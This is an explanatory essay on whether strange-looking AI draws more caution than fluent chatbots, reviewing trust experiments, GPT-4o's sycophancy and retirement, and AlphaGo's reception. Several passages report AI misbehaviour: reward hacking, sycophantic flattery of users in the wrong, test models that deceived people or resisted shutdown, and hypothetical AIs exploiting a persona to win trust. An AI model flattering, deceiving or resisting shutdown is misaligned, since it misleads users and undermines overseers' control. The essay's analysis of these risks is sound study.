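# Whether visibly alien AI systems would draw more appropriate caution than fluent chatbots

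## The claim and how it can be tested

AI systems differ in how human they appear. A chatbot answers in sentences that a person could have written, while a program that taught itself a board game may play moves that no person would consider. People who worry about the dangers of AI disagree about which appearance makes the public, researchers and governments more careful. Some think that chatbots falsely reassure people by talking like them, and that plainly strange systems would have kept everyone more alert. Others reply that humanlike machines are the ones that frighten people, and that strange game-playing programs mostly won admiration. The dangers range from bad advice, through fraud and hacking, to human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe (existential risk).

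### Why chatbots sound human and game-players need not

Nearly all current chatbots are language models: AI systems that developers first train to predict text and then, usually, train further to act as assistants. In the first stage engineers cut an enormous body of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in a text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make this sum as small as possible:

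−Σ log p(token *t* | all tokens before *t*)

The sum grows quickly when the model gives a low probability to the token the writer used. Because people wrote most of the text, the model scores well by continuing a passage as a person would. This leads directly to fluency, the ability to produce language that reads as if a competent person wrote it. Later training shapes the fluent predictor into a polite and helpful character.

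A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error to maximise the expected total of a score called the reward. That score doesn't depend on whether the agent behaves like a person, so the agent will look ordinary if a human way of playing earns the most points, but training will push it towards bizarre behaviour if that earns more. Self-play, in which an agent improves by playing against copies of itself, removes even the indirect influence of human examples. Sometimes the agent scores well on the measured goal in a way that defeats the designers' purpose, which researchers call reward hacking.

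Some AI systems now combine the two methods. *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (AI Frontiers, 2025) explains that developers of "reasoning" models start with an ordinary language model and then reward it for correct answers to problems that a computer can check. This second phase resembles the training of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by self-play. A system can therefore owe much of its ability to trial and error and still talk like a person. For this reason, a system counts as "visibly alien" here only if an ordinary observer can see that it behaves unlike a person, no matter how unhuman its inner workings are.

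### The false-reassurance argument

As he left Google in 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told The Spectator that it was as if aliens had landed and people had not noticed "because they speak very good English" (*Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*). Vojta Kovařík (2023) gave a longer version of the argument in an internet forum post, *AI Awareness through Interaction with Blatantly Alien Models*. He pointed out that companies work to make their products seem human. They give the assistant a human name and the same kind of chat window people use to write to friends. When a user points out a mistake, the assistant apologises as though ashamed. Kovařík thought that if more people understood intuitively how alien these systems are, better regulation and safety practice might follow.

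The argument has four steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The argument starts from the claim that people judge unfamiliar minds by their own. Psychologists call attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human anthropomorphism, and a common explanation is that self-knowledge is what people can most readily draw on. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) tested this with money at stake. They asked 300 Americans to make choices about gambles, delayed payments, gifts to strangers and simple strategic games, and then to predict what a chatbot would choose on a user's behalf in the same problems. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to the average human choice than to the actual choice of the model, GPT-4o. Individuals also tended to predict whatever they had chosen themselves, and people with more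 experience of such systems did no better. A new group of 300 who predicted other people's choices projected themselves about as strongly but were much more accurate, so the habit works tolerably well on human minds, which are the ones people developed it for.

The next claim is that fluent language leads people to trust a chatbot as they would trust a person. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call the underlying tendency to sense a mind behind coherent, responsive language "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. People may keep this impression even when they know they are talking to a computer. This is the weakest of the four steps, because people can sense a mind in a system without trusting it more. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that people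 who found a system more human did not rate its competence any higher.

The third step is that a process quite unlike a human upbringing produced the system. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, another forum post, makes the general point that a system can predict something well without resembling it internally. Learning to predict human text therefore doesn't prove whether a system thinks like the people who wrote it.

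The argument concludes from these premises that the trust may fail where it matters. Kovařík's best example is the apology. When a person says "I am sorry" or "I promise", the words are tied to moods and a reputation, so they give some indication of later conduct. The same words from a language model may not carry that information. He also feared systems that keep up a persona to win someone's trust and then exploit it, more patiently than any human swindler could.

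He and colleagues worked out how a misjudgement of this sort turns into bad decisions. Let *b* be the gap, in a given problem, between the machine's choice and what would suit the average person, and let *θ* be the distance between one user's tastes and the average. If the gaps cancel out across problems, the real expected loss from handing over a decision is E[*b*²] + *θ*². The user perceives a smaller one:

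*r*²E[*b*²] + (1 − *ρ*)²*θ*²

Here *r*, between 0 and 1, is the share of the machine's bias that the user foresees, and *ρ*, also between 0 and 1, is how far the user reads personal tastes into the machine. A user who foresees half the bias perceives only a quarter of the loss it causes, and so delegates too much. Reducing the machine's bias can leave such a user worse off, because the user would not delegate to a very biased machine but will delegate to a somewhat less biased one that is still not good enough. This theoretical result shows that a system can be safer when it is more obviously unsuitable.

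One small experiment, reported in *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024), comes close to testing the whole argument. Participants assigned 60 mathematics problems to either a human or an AI and saw the result each time. The humans did better than the AI on easy problems (78% correct against 66%) but far worse on hard ones (23% against 66%), so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. For 59 participants, the AI had a name and its answers appeared as if someone were typing them. For another 58, it was a nameless "black box". By the end, 34% of the first group were giving every problem to the AI, compared with 15% of the second, and 55% of the first group had found the best policy, compared with 73% of the second. The groups were small and the stakes trivial, but the less human presentation made participants more cautious and better at choosing when to use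 the AI.

In a second experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents some useless answers from a parenting chatbot. Some parents saw errors a person might make, and others saw errors no sensible person would make. The strange errors reduced trust much more, and fewer of the parents who saw them chose to receive a link to the chatbot (39% against 49%). Most of the chatbot's answers were good, so its visible strangeness made these parents more careful than its record justified.

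### The opposing argument

In *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* (2025), AI safety writer Seth Herd accepts that anthropomorphism is dangerous when it leads people to assume that a machine shares human kindness. But he points out that people also know that humans pursue goals stubbornly, understand their situation, deceive one another and are sometimes very dangerous. Researchers worry about these same properties in advanced AI. Someone who sees a machine as a sort of person may therefore become suspicious of it sooner than someone who sees it as a calculator. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), a survey study of public attitudes, similarly warns that people who attribute too few human traits to an AI may fail to take the precautions that an unpredictable agent requires.

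Herd held this view only weakly. He wrote that humans have inborn mechanisms that sustain their concern for others and that AI systems lack them, so anyone who uses the comparison has to stress this difference each time. He also conceded that encouraging humanlike AI might speed up AI development in general. A reader raised what seems the more serious objection, that some users had already fallen in love with their chatbots, and love doesn't usually make people more alert to danger. Herd answered that reactions would vary but that the average person would move closer to the truth, though neither he nor the reader had data on this.

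Herd's later post does not fit neatly into either camp. *A Country of Alien Idiots in a Datacenter* (November 2025) imagines a near future full of AI agents that are useful but not yet competent. Businesses give them work slightly beyond what they can reliably do, and the agents make plans, pursue goals and make mistakes no employee would. People recoil because the agents seem half human. On this account, neither fluency nor strangeness is enough to cause that reaction. An agent has to seem human enough for people to credit it with intentions, and then do something that makes those intentions look wrong. Herd expected such incidents to shift opinion strongly, though perhaps too late to affect how companies build the most dangerous systems.

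### Whether language models are alien, and whether that is dangerous

Both arguments assume that language models are strange beneath their fluency. A commenter on Kovařík's post disagreed, writing that the models "are not in fact highly alien" because brains and artificial neural networks both learn through many small, local adjustments, and neuroscientists study one to learn about the other. Kovařík replied by distinguishing feeling alien from being alien. In his sense, a system feels alien if it seems odd to deal with, and is alien if it could sometimes behave as a human never would, even if it seldom does. He cited chatbots that wrote good essays but could not count the words in a sentence. That example describes the models of 2023, but the distinction does not depend on it.

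The distinction also exposes a problem with Kovařík's own remedies. He suggested building demonstration AIs that switch personality without warning or take commands absurdly literally. Another commenter objected that real language models mostly do neither, so these demonstrations would frighten people with invented faults, and called that propaganda. A third referred to the popular drawing of a language model as a monster behind a smiling mask, and preferred taking the mask off to painting a scarier one. Kovařík agreed in part. The objection seems right, and fearing invented faults would not protect people from a system's real ones.

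A further question is whether alien motives are themselves unsafe. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join the AI company Anthropic, discusses this in the eighth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He is responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods produce AIs with a tangle of inhuman drives, which will lead to catastrophe once the AIs are powerful enough. Carlsmith finds it plausible that AIs would have such drives but doubts that catastrophe follows. He argues that an AI reshaping the world in pursuit of its own long-term goals would need almost perfect goals to be safe, whereas one that follows instructions only needs to refuse to grab power in the situations it actually encounters.

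Carlsmith draws an analogy with programs that classify images. Specially altered pictures that would not fool a person can fool these programs, which shows that they do not see as people do, but they still label most new photographs correctly. He similarly imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. Such an AI is a threat only if the two differ in a case where a lie would be catastrophic. Carlsmith does not find this very comforting, because people cannot easily predict how an unfamiliar concept will apply to a new case. He calls dependence on AIs with such motives "an extremely scary situation".

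If he is right, strange AI systems call for some extra caution because they are unpredictable, but strangeness is a poor measure of danger. Carlsmith notes that models that deceived people or resisted shutdown in tests mostly did so for goals that humans can easily understand. AI Frontiers adds that being humanlike doesn't stop humans from endangering one another on a large scale. A public that watched only for strange behavior would overlook an AI that schemed in a familiar way.

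### What counts as caution

"Caution" covers several things that need not move together. Four are measurable, at least roughly:

- Stated worry is what people tell pollsters and journalists.
- Reliance is acting on a system's output without checking it, so less reliance means more caution.
- Researchers' practice covers the tests they run, the limits they place on systems and the work they choose to do.
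- Government action means laws, inspections, safety institutes and public money.

A person can tell a pollster that AI may end civilisation and still paste AI legal advice into a contract the same afternoon. Alarm can also fail to reach governments. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026) describes AIs that may meet an inadequate response even when their aims are recognisably bad and their methods recognisably dangerous. The paper notes some similarity between its scenario and Herd's.

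Caution is appropriate when it matches the real danger in both size and target, so more caution is not always better. False reassurance means feeling safer about a system than the evidence warrants because of how it appears, and it leads to too little caution. The parents who abandoned a mostly accurate chatbot were too cautious. People direct caution at the wrong target when they guard against something a system will not do and neglect what it might do. The right amount of caution is easy to judge where someone has counted the errors, as with mathematics problems. Nobody has such a count for existential risk, so the fair standard is what informed people could have known at the time.

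The two hypotheses then make different predictions.

| Measure | If fluency reassures falsely | If humanlike AI calls up the right fears |
|---|---|---|
| Stated worry | Jumps when a system behaves strangely, and fades as people get used to fluent chatbots | Grows as systems become more humanlike, while strange game-players arouse mainly curiosity |
| Reliance | Higher for humanlike systems than their accuracy justifies | No higher for humanlike systems, which users check as they would check a stranger |
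| Researchers' practice | Strange behaviour leads to new tests and limits, and fluent behaviour to fewer | Fluent models lead to more safety work than strange game-players did |
| Government action | Follows visibly strange incidents | Follows the spread of fluent chatbots, and aims at deception and loss of control |

History does not provide a clean test of this table, because AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program of 2016, and ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, differed in much more than appearance. AlphaGo played a board game that most people watched from a distance, if at all, while ChatGPT wrote homework and computer code for anyone with an internet connection, at a time when AI in general was far more capable. If ChatGPT caused more worry, its usefulness, reach or release date might explain that just as well as its fluency. Laboratory experiments can vary appearance alone, but they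 mostly measure reliance over minutes or weeks and cannot show what leads parliaments to act. The most informative historical cases are fluent chatbots that suddenly turned strange, because their appearance changed while the product and its users stayed largely the same.

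## Experiments on humanlike design, and users' attachment to GPT-4o

The cleanest way to test whether human-likeness reassures people is to give everyone the same advice and vary only the adviser's manner. Several research groups ran roughly this experiment in 2025 and 2026. They consistently found that friendly, personal language makes a chatbot seem more human. It is much less clear whether such language also makes people careless, and the largest experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the one in its abstract.

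### A financial adviser in eight designs

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, asked 1,256 people, mostly Americans, to consult a chatbot about investing their savings. The chatbot had either a picture of a computer or a photograph of a person, and its name was either "bot#156" or "David". It wrote either in a distant, procedural style or in a friendly one with small talk. Each participant saw one of the eight possible combinations. They then rated how human the chatbot seemed, how much they trusted it, and how risky it would be to follow its recommendation.

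The researchers distinguished two kinds of trust. Cognitive trust is confidence that the adviser is competent and reliable, and affective trust is the feeling that it is warm and means well. They expected human-likeness to affect perceived risk by way of trust. Statisticians call this mediation: one thing is connected with another through a third. Let *H* be how human the adviser seemed, *C* cognitive trust and *R* perceived risk. Leaving out the constants and the adjustments for age, gender, education and income, the fitted equations are:

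*C* = 0.218*H*

*R* = 0.154*H* − 0.320*C*

The path through trust is the product of two coefficients, 0.218 × (−0.320), or about −0.07. People who saw the adviser as one point more human had more confidence in its competence, and that confidence went with a perceived risk 0.07 points lower on a seven-point scale. The second equation also has a direct term of 0.154, which brings the total to 0.154 − 0.070 = 0.084. Overall, people who found the adviser more human thought its recommendation slightly riskier.

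Affective trust did not lower perceived risk either. It rose by 0.40 points for each one-point increase in human-likeness, but people with more of it saw slightly more risk in one analysis, and another analysis found no reliable connection. According to the abstract, both kinds of trust reduce perceived risk, but the results support this only for cognitive trust.

All these figures relate one rating to another, and the researchers randomly assigned only the designs. The designs had no significant effect on either kind of trust, but they also barely changed how human the adviser seemed. The most humanlike version scored only 0.57 points above the most machine-like one on that measure. Writing style made the most difference, the photograph made a little, and the name "David" made none. If the first equation holds, a gap of 0.57 points should raise cognitive trust by about 0.12 points, which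 is hard to detect with some 157 people per design. The null result is therefore weak evidence against the false-reassurance argument. But it leaves open the possibility that some people tend to give higher ratings, and so rate chatbots as both more human and more trustworthy. Reani and colleagues say that their analysis does not establish causation.

They also looked for moderation, meaning that the strength of a connection depends on another factor, here how much participants thought they knew about finance. The table gives the change in perceived risk associated with each extra point of human-likeness. Its last column adds the two paths and leaves out affective trust.

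| Self-rated financial knowledge | Path through cognitive trust | Direct path | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (2.3 out of 7) | −0.093 | +0.042 | −0.051 |
| High (5.6 out of 7) | −0.060 | +0.161 | +0.101 |

For people who knew little, the direct path was too small to distinguish from zero, so the reassuring indirect path dominated. Going from the bottom of the human-likeness scale to the top would lower their perceived risk by about 0.3 points, but raise it by about 0.6 points for people who thought they knew a lot. The abstract reports a positive indirect effect for this second group, but in the results the effect is negative and weaker than in the first group. The evidence that knowledge weakens the link between human-likeness and trust is fairly firm, while the evidence that it changes the direct link with risk is borderline.

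Reani and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable people may take an emotional tone as a sign that they are being sold something. If so, a humanlike manner triggers a fear that people learned from other people, much as Seth Herd predicts, but only in those who know what an investment sales pitch sounds like. The humanlike manner may have reassured the novices, who most need to be careful. But the experiment had no correct answer for how risky the recommendation was, so it cannot show whether the novices saw too little risk or the others saw too much.

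### Whether people check a friendly chatbot

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) used questions that had correct answers, and recorded what people did as well as what they felt. They gave 199 participants six hard multiple-choice questions, such as which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. A chatbot showed an answer to each question, three of them right and three wrong. For about half the participants, the chatbot's tone was neutral. For the rest, it began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. Participants could search the web or ask another AI system, and a browser extension logged every page they opened.

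The chatbot's warmth had no significant effect on whether people checked its answers by opening ordinary websites, consulting another AI, or questioning the chatbot further. Checking was mostly a personal habit, with 82 participants visiting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. The best predictor of checking was how much participants trusted chatbots in general, but the researchers asked about this only after the task, which might have influenced their responses.

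Warmth did affect people's final choices. When the chatbot was wrong, the warm version roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with it. Someone with an even chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a two-in-three chance of accepting it from the warm one. If warmth made no difference, a result at least this strong would turn up about 3% of the time.

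This is the most direct evidence for false reassurance among the recent experiments, but it has several weaknesses. Warmth increased agreement with correct answers nearly as much as with wrong ones, though the result for correct answers narrowly missed statistical significance. Friendliness may therefore make people more agreeable in general without making them worse at spotting errors. When the warm chatbot was wrong, its users were not significantly less accurate, perhaps because people who rejected its answer often picked another wrong one. Participants rated even the neutral chatbot as fairly warm (4.8 out of 7, against 5.7 for the warm one), so comparing the warm chatbot with a colder system might have shown a bigger difference.

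*Personality over Precision* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025), an earlier survey by the same team, examined whether people would knowingly accept errors in exchange for a more human manner. It compared 113 people who used both ChatGPT and Google every day with 60 who used only Google daily. On five-point scales, the daily ChatGPT users rated ChatGPT as more humanlike (3.97 against 3.03) and more trustworthy (4.30 against 3.47) than the Google-only group did. They were also more willing to prefer it for being humanlike "despite incorrect or misleading information" (3.52 against 2.72). The survey can't show whether daily use increases trust or trusting people become daily users, but it does suggest that some users know about the errors and accept them.

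People's views of a chatbot can also be changed without changing the chatbot. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, showed 470 Americans either no video or a video of about five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion video attributed more mental capacities to the models, such as having intentions. The machine and tool videos did not change such beliefs. Nine months later, in a second experiment with 604 people, the machine video made participants less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. People therefore became more watchful without changing their beliefs about whether the system had a mind, which makes it less likely that belief in a mind causes careless use.

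### Warmth, competence and unease

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) separated warmth from competence, two qualities that usually come together in a good chatbot. They instructed a model to show low, medium or high warmth, and separately low, medium or high competence, meaning how capable and coherent it was. Fifty-eight people, most of them students, talked with every combination. On seven-point scales, high warmth made the chatbot seem 1.3 points more human than low warmth, while competence made no significant difference. High competence raised trust by 2.3 points compared with low competence, while high warmth raised it by only 0.6 compared with low warmth.

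Another 57 people talked to chatbots that showed different amounts of two kinds of empathy. People found a chatbot more human but no more trustworthy when it seemed to share the user's feelings. When it showed that it understood how the user felt, they found it more human and also trusted it more, by about half a point.

The researchers collected ratings and did not observe whether anyone checked an answer. Still, the result weakens the simplest version of the false-reassurance argument, in which people trust a chatbot because it seems like a person. Fluent answers may reassure people mostly because they sound competent. A language model can give a false answer in coherent prose, which will still sound competent after a designer removes the emojis, name and photograph. If so, a stiff, impersonal chatbot would be nearly as reassuring as a charming one until its mistakes started to show.

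In some older studies, human-likeness increased people's sense of risk. Reani and colleagues describe an experiment by Aubel, Pikturniene and Joye (2022) on service robots in banks, which varied only the robots' looks. Perceived risk was higher again when the robots looked very human, rather than falling steadily as human-likeness increased. This pattern resembles the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at something almost but not quite human. In a study of slot machines by Kim and McGill (2011), human features made gambling seem riskier to people who felt powerless and less risky to people who felt powerful. Neither experiment involved a language model, and a text chatbot has no face that could look almost human, but both show that human features don't always reduce people's sense of risk.

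These experiments can't settle the larger dispute. They measure trust in one adviser, usually in a single sitting, whereas worry about AI as a technology is measured by opinion polls. None of them includes a game-playing agent or any other visibly alien system. Even "bot#156" wrote competent English and recommended an investment, so that experiment compared a friendly, fluent adviser with a formal, fluent one. The nameless black box in Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics experiment came closer to being visibly alien, and there the less human presentation clearly helped.

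### GPT-4o: flattery, protest and retirement

The experiments also reveal little about what happens when people talk to the same chatbot every day for months, but the history of GPT-4o gives some idea. OpenAI released the model in May 2024 and made it the default in ChatGPT. After an update in late April 2025, it praised users so lavishly that many complained or posted the results as jokes. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and said publicly that training had given too much weight to short-term user feedback, such as thumbs-up ratings. Some expert testers had felt beforehand that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the users who tried it liked it.

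Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its users too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how common it is and how it affects people. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only cases in which the forum had decided that they were. Eleven language models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases on average. One of the models was the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Cheng, Lee and colleagues note in their 2025 preprint that this version came before the update that caused the backlash, so GPT-4o was already siding with people who were in the wrong months before users complained of flattery.

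In the first of three experiments, 804 people imagined themselves as the writer of such a post. Some read a reply from GPT-4o that took their side, and others a reply that agreed with the forum. Each reply was written either in a neutral style or like a message from a close friend. Those whose reply took their side rated themselves about two points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the others did, and were 28% less willing to apologise or make amends. The style made no significant difference to either result.

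A second experiment varied whether its 801 participants believed that a person or an AI had written the reply. They trusted the supposed AI less and thought its advice worse, but the advice influenced their judgement just as much. People can therefore distrust a source and still be swayed by it, which is a problem for any measure of caution based on how much people say they trust AI.

In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's conduct as either justified or unjustified. The flattering version left people 25% more convinced they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted it somewhat more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. The "dependence" in the paper's title is based on this last answer, which shows a stated intention after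 one conversation rather than a habit.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people feel guilty. In the third experiment, nobody had judged who was at fault, so the flattery may have been correct for any one participant. This problem doesn't affect the first two experiments, where the forum had ruled against the writer in every case.

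The participants' comments bear most directly on false reassurance. Many called the flattering chatbot objective, fair or honest, and in the preprint such descriptions were about equally common among people whose chatbot had criticised them. The flattery worked without participants recognising it. When the April 2025 update made the flattery excessive, users noticed and OpenAI acted within days. An earlier version with subtler flattery had been in use for months without a comparable outcry. This supports part of Kovařík's argument, since the behaviour attracted attention only when it became strange. But the machine-like style in the first experiment offered no protection, so making chatbots sound less human would not have solved this problem.

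In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that the new model came with a choice of personalities, and that OpenAI's release notes advertised less sycophancy and fewer unnecessary emojis. Many users were upset. Some wrote that they had lost a friend, while others had practical complaints about GPT-5 or about work they had built around the old model. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

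OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. This figure probably understates the attachment, because only paying users could still choose the model. Even so, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is several hundred thousand people. Nobody knows how many of them were emotionally attached to the model and how many just preferred its prose.

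The protests lend some support to the objection a reader made to Herd, that people in love with a chatbot do not become more alert to danger. The protesters wanted to keep a model whose replacement OpenAI had advertised as less flattering, and they knew they were talking to a machine. Yet *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) found that AI created more closeness than human partners in online text exchanges, but only when it was labelled as human. The label evidently matters less over months of daily use. Kadambi and colleagues also mention surveys in which many people with close relationships to AI systems described distress when the system's behaviour changed.

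Attachment differs from reliance, and a user who grieved for GPT-4o may still have checked its facts. Other people, mostly journalists, researchers and bereaved families, became more cautious about chatbots like GPT-4o, while the users most attached to it campaigned to keep it. Cheng and colleagues cite reports from 2025 that linked sycophantic chatbots to delusions, self-harm and suicide, including a lawsuit against OpenAI over a teenager's death, and they ask regulators to require tests for sycophancy before release. Their experiments had measured a mild form of the harm that this caution is aimed at.

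## AlphaGo and its successors: public fear, state investment and players' trust

None of the experiments on chatbot design included a system that behaved in plainly unhuman ways, as AlphaGo did. In March 2016 this program from DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, won four of five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history. According to Google's Korean blog, tens of millions of people watched live in China, and sales of Go boards jumped in South Korea. If visible strangeness makes people careful, the match should have made its audience more careful about AI.

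In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

No computer can examine every way a game of Go might continue. DeepMind's David Silver and colleagues described a way around this in *Nature* in January 2016. They first trained a neural network, called the policy network, to predict the next move in games between strong human players. They then had versions of this network play one another and adjusted them to win more often. They used positions from these games to train another network, the value network, to estimate who would win from a given position.

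During a match AlphaGo used both networks to search a tree of possible continuations. At each position *s* in the tree it followed the move *a* with the highest value of:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* · *P*(*s*, *a*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

*Q* is the average result of the continuations explored through that move, *P* is the probability the policy network gives the move, and *N* is how many times the search has tried it. The factor *c*, which grows as the search goes on, sets how much weight the search gives to little-explored moves. At the end of each line of play, the program combined the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game. After many thousands of these explorations, it played the move it had tried most often.

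A program that starts by imitating people can end up playing a move that people would be very unlikely to make. The second term favours moves that people would make, but it shrinks for each move as the search tries it. Suppose two moves look equally good, and the policy network gives one a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.0001. The search will try the first about 5,000 times before it tries the second. From then on the results matter more and more, and AlphaGo will play the strange move if it keeps leading to good positions.

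On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones on the fourth. Players had long considered this too far from the edge so early in the game, because it lets the opponent take solid territory along the side in return for a vague influence over the centre. One of the English-language commentators thought it was a mistake, and Lee took more than ten minutes to answer. DeepMind later said that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000. The stone proved useful in fighting elsewhere on the board, and AlphaGo won. *The technological drama of AI* (Minocher, 2024) recounts how media coverage then presented the move as a sign of superhuman intelligence. Experts had at first been suspicious of the move because it was strange, but they admired its strangeness once AlphaGo had won.

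AI researchers drew their lessons more from AlphaGo's win than from its style of play. For *AlphaGo and AI Fears* (2016), Conn interviewed several of them for the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, saw nothing radically new in AlphaGo's design and concluded that existing techniques "may be more powerful than we thought". Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, thought that fewer breakthroughs might remain before AI could match humans' general abilities. These cautious conclusions would have followed even if AlphaGo had beaten Lee with conventional moves.

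### Dread of a humanlike opponent

AlphaGo aroused fear, not only admiration. Oh and colleagues (2017), in *Us vs. Them*, interviewed 22 people about the match and found that they dreaded AI as a potential existential threat. But the participants also anthropomorphised AlphaGo, speaking of it as an "other" as if it were comparable to a human being, even though it had no face or voice and could not hold a conversation.

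The setting made it easy to think of AlphaGo as a person. A DeepMind researcher sat opposite Lee and placed the program's stones, so the audience saw two men playing Go. After the match the Korea Baduk Association, which governs professional Go in the country, gave AlphaGo an honorary ninth dan, the highest rank a person can hold. A *Nature* editorial quoted by Minocher described the program as having intuition. The interviews cannot show whether people feared AlphaGo because it played so strangely or because they had come to see it as a rival with a will of its own. The second explanation fits Seth Herd's view that people become suspicious of machines when they think of them as persons.

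Reactions also differed between countries. The South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* cites a Korean headline about the "horrifying evolution" of AI and a Go correspondent's account of a gloomy night on which many people drank. Chinese newspapers were calmer. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises a study by Curran, Sun and Hong, which compared 27 Chinese and 30 American newspaper articles and found that the Chinese ones more often portrayed AlphaGo as non-threatening. The researchers attributed this to cultural differences, including what Go means in each country. On the day of the first game, a Chinese news site published an interview by Zhu (2016) under a headline that quoted a scientist calling it normal for robots to surpass humans. The scientist argued that people have always built tools that outdo them at something, which frees them to deal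 with harder matters.

Fifty-seven articles are a small sample, and newspaper coverage may not reflect public opinion. Still, if strangeness had a strong effect of its own, it should have shown up in both countries. People's existing beliefs about machines, and whether the losing champion was from their own country, seem to have mattered at least as much.

Polls give a better, though imprecise, idea of how widespread the fear was. Three days after the last game, YouGov (2016) reminded 5,018 British adults of AlphaGo's victory and asked whether the future of AI made them more excited or more afraid. The answers split 31%, 32% and 37%, so at most 37% were mainly afraid, even after this reminder.

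The Korea Press Foundation polled 1,041 adults in South Korea one April, probably in 2017. SGGP's *S. Koreans worried 4th industrial revolution will threaten jobs* reports that 89.9% expected the "fourth industrial revolution", a popular name for the changes that AI and related technologies would bring, to shrink the job market, up 24.3 percentage points from a year before. About three-quarters worried about their own jobs, but 82.6% thought the revolution would benefit mankind. If the poll was in 2017, the earlier one came only weeks after the AlphaGo match. In that case, most of the rise came later, as politicians and newspapers talked about the revolution, so the match alone can't explain it.

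Korean newspapers had a similar focus. *Analysis of Subject Category on Artificial Intelligence Discourse in Newspaper Articles* (2017) examined 525 articles from two national dailies, published from January 2016 to June 2017. The main policy problems it identified were job losses and harm from AI errors or misuse. These worries were reasonable, but they did not depend on AI being alien. Employers replace workers with machines that do the job well enough, whether or not the machines look unusual.

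### Fear of falling behind

On 17 March 2016, two days after the last game of the AlphaGo match, the South Korean president, Park Geun-hye, announced a large increase in public AI spending. GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research* gives the sum as one trillion won over five years. Part of the money would support a research centre that private companies were setting up near Seoul. Park also formed a council to overhaul the country's research and development. In a speech quoted in Behind the Black's *South Korea commits almost a billion dollars to AI research*, she called Korea "ironically lucky" because, thanks to the "AlphaGo shock", it had learned the importance of AI "before it is too late".

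She meant too late to compete. The same account describes widespread public concern about what AI could do, along with many headlines about South Korea falling behind in a crucial industry. A government that fears a technology pays for safety tests, sets limits and writes rules. The Korean programme mostly paid for laboratories and tried to move faster, as a government does when it fears falling behind. Some academics objected to the programme, but on the grounds that the money would go to industry.

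The timing suggests that the match was partly an occasion to announce existing plans, since officials could hardly have designed a programme of this size in two days. Public attention still mattered, and the World Bank's *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?* describes the science ministry's strategy for the AI industry as a response to it. Businesses were slower to react. A year after the match, a Hyundai Research Institute survey reported by Korea Exposé found that 90% of Korean firms knew little or nothing about the fourth industrial revolution, and around 70% were not preparing for it.

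China reacted later and on a larger scale. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. The authorities stopped the live broadcast inside China. Less than two months later the State Council, China's cabinet, published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. The plan's goals were for China to match the leading countries by 2020 and to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth a trillion yuan a year.

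Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's Chinese business, argued in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018) that the AlphaGo matches were China's "Sputnik moment", comparing them to the 1957 Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into a space race. The New York Times reported in 2017 that professors who had advised the Chinese government believed the victory over Lee Sedol had made a strong impression on politicians. These accounts come from well-placed people, but they don't show that China would not have made such a plan without AlphaGo. The government had already issued a smaller AI programme in May 2016, and it had economic and military reasons to want a lead in AI. AlphaGo more plausibly added urgency to the plan than caused it.

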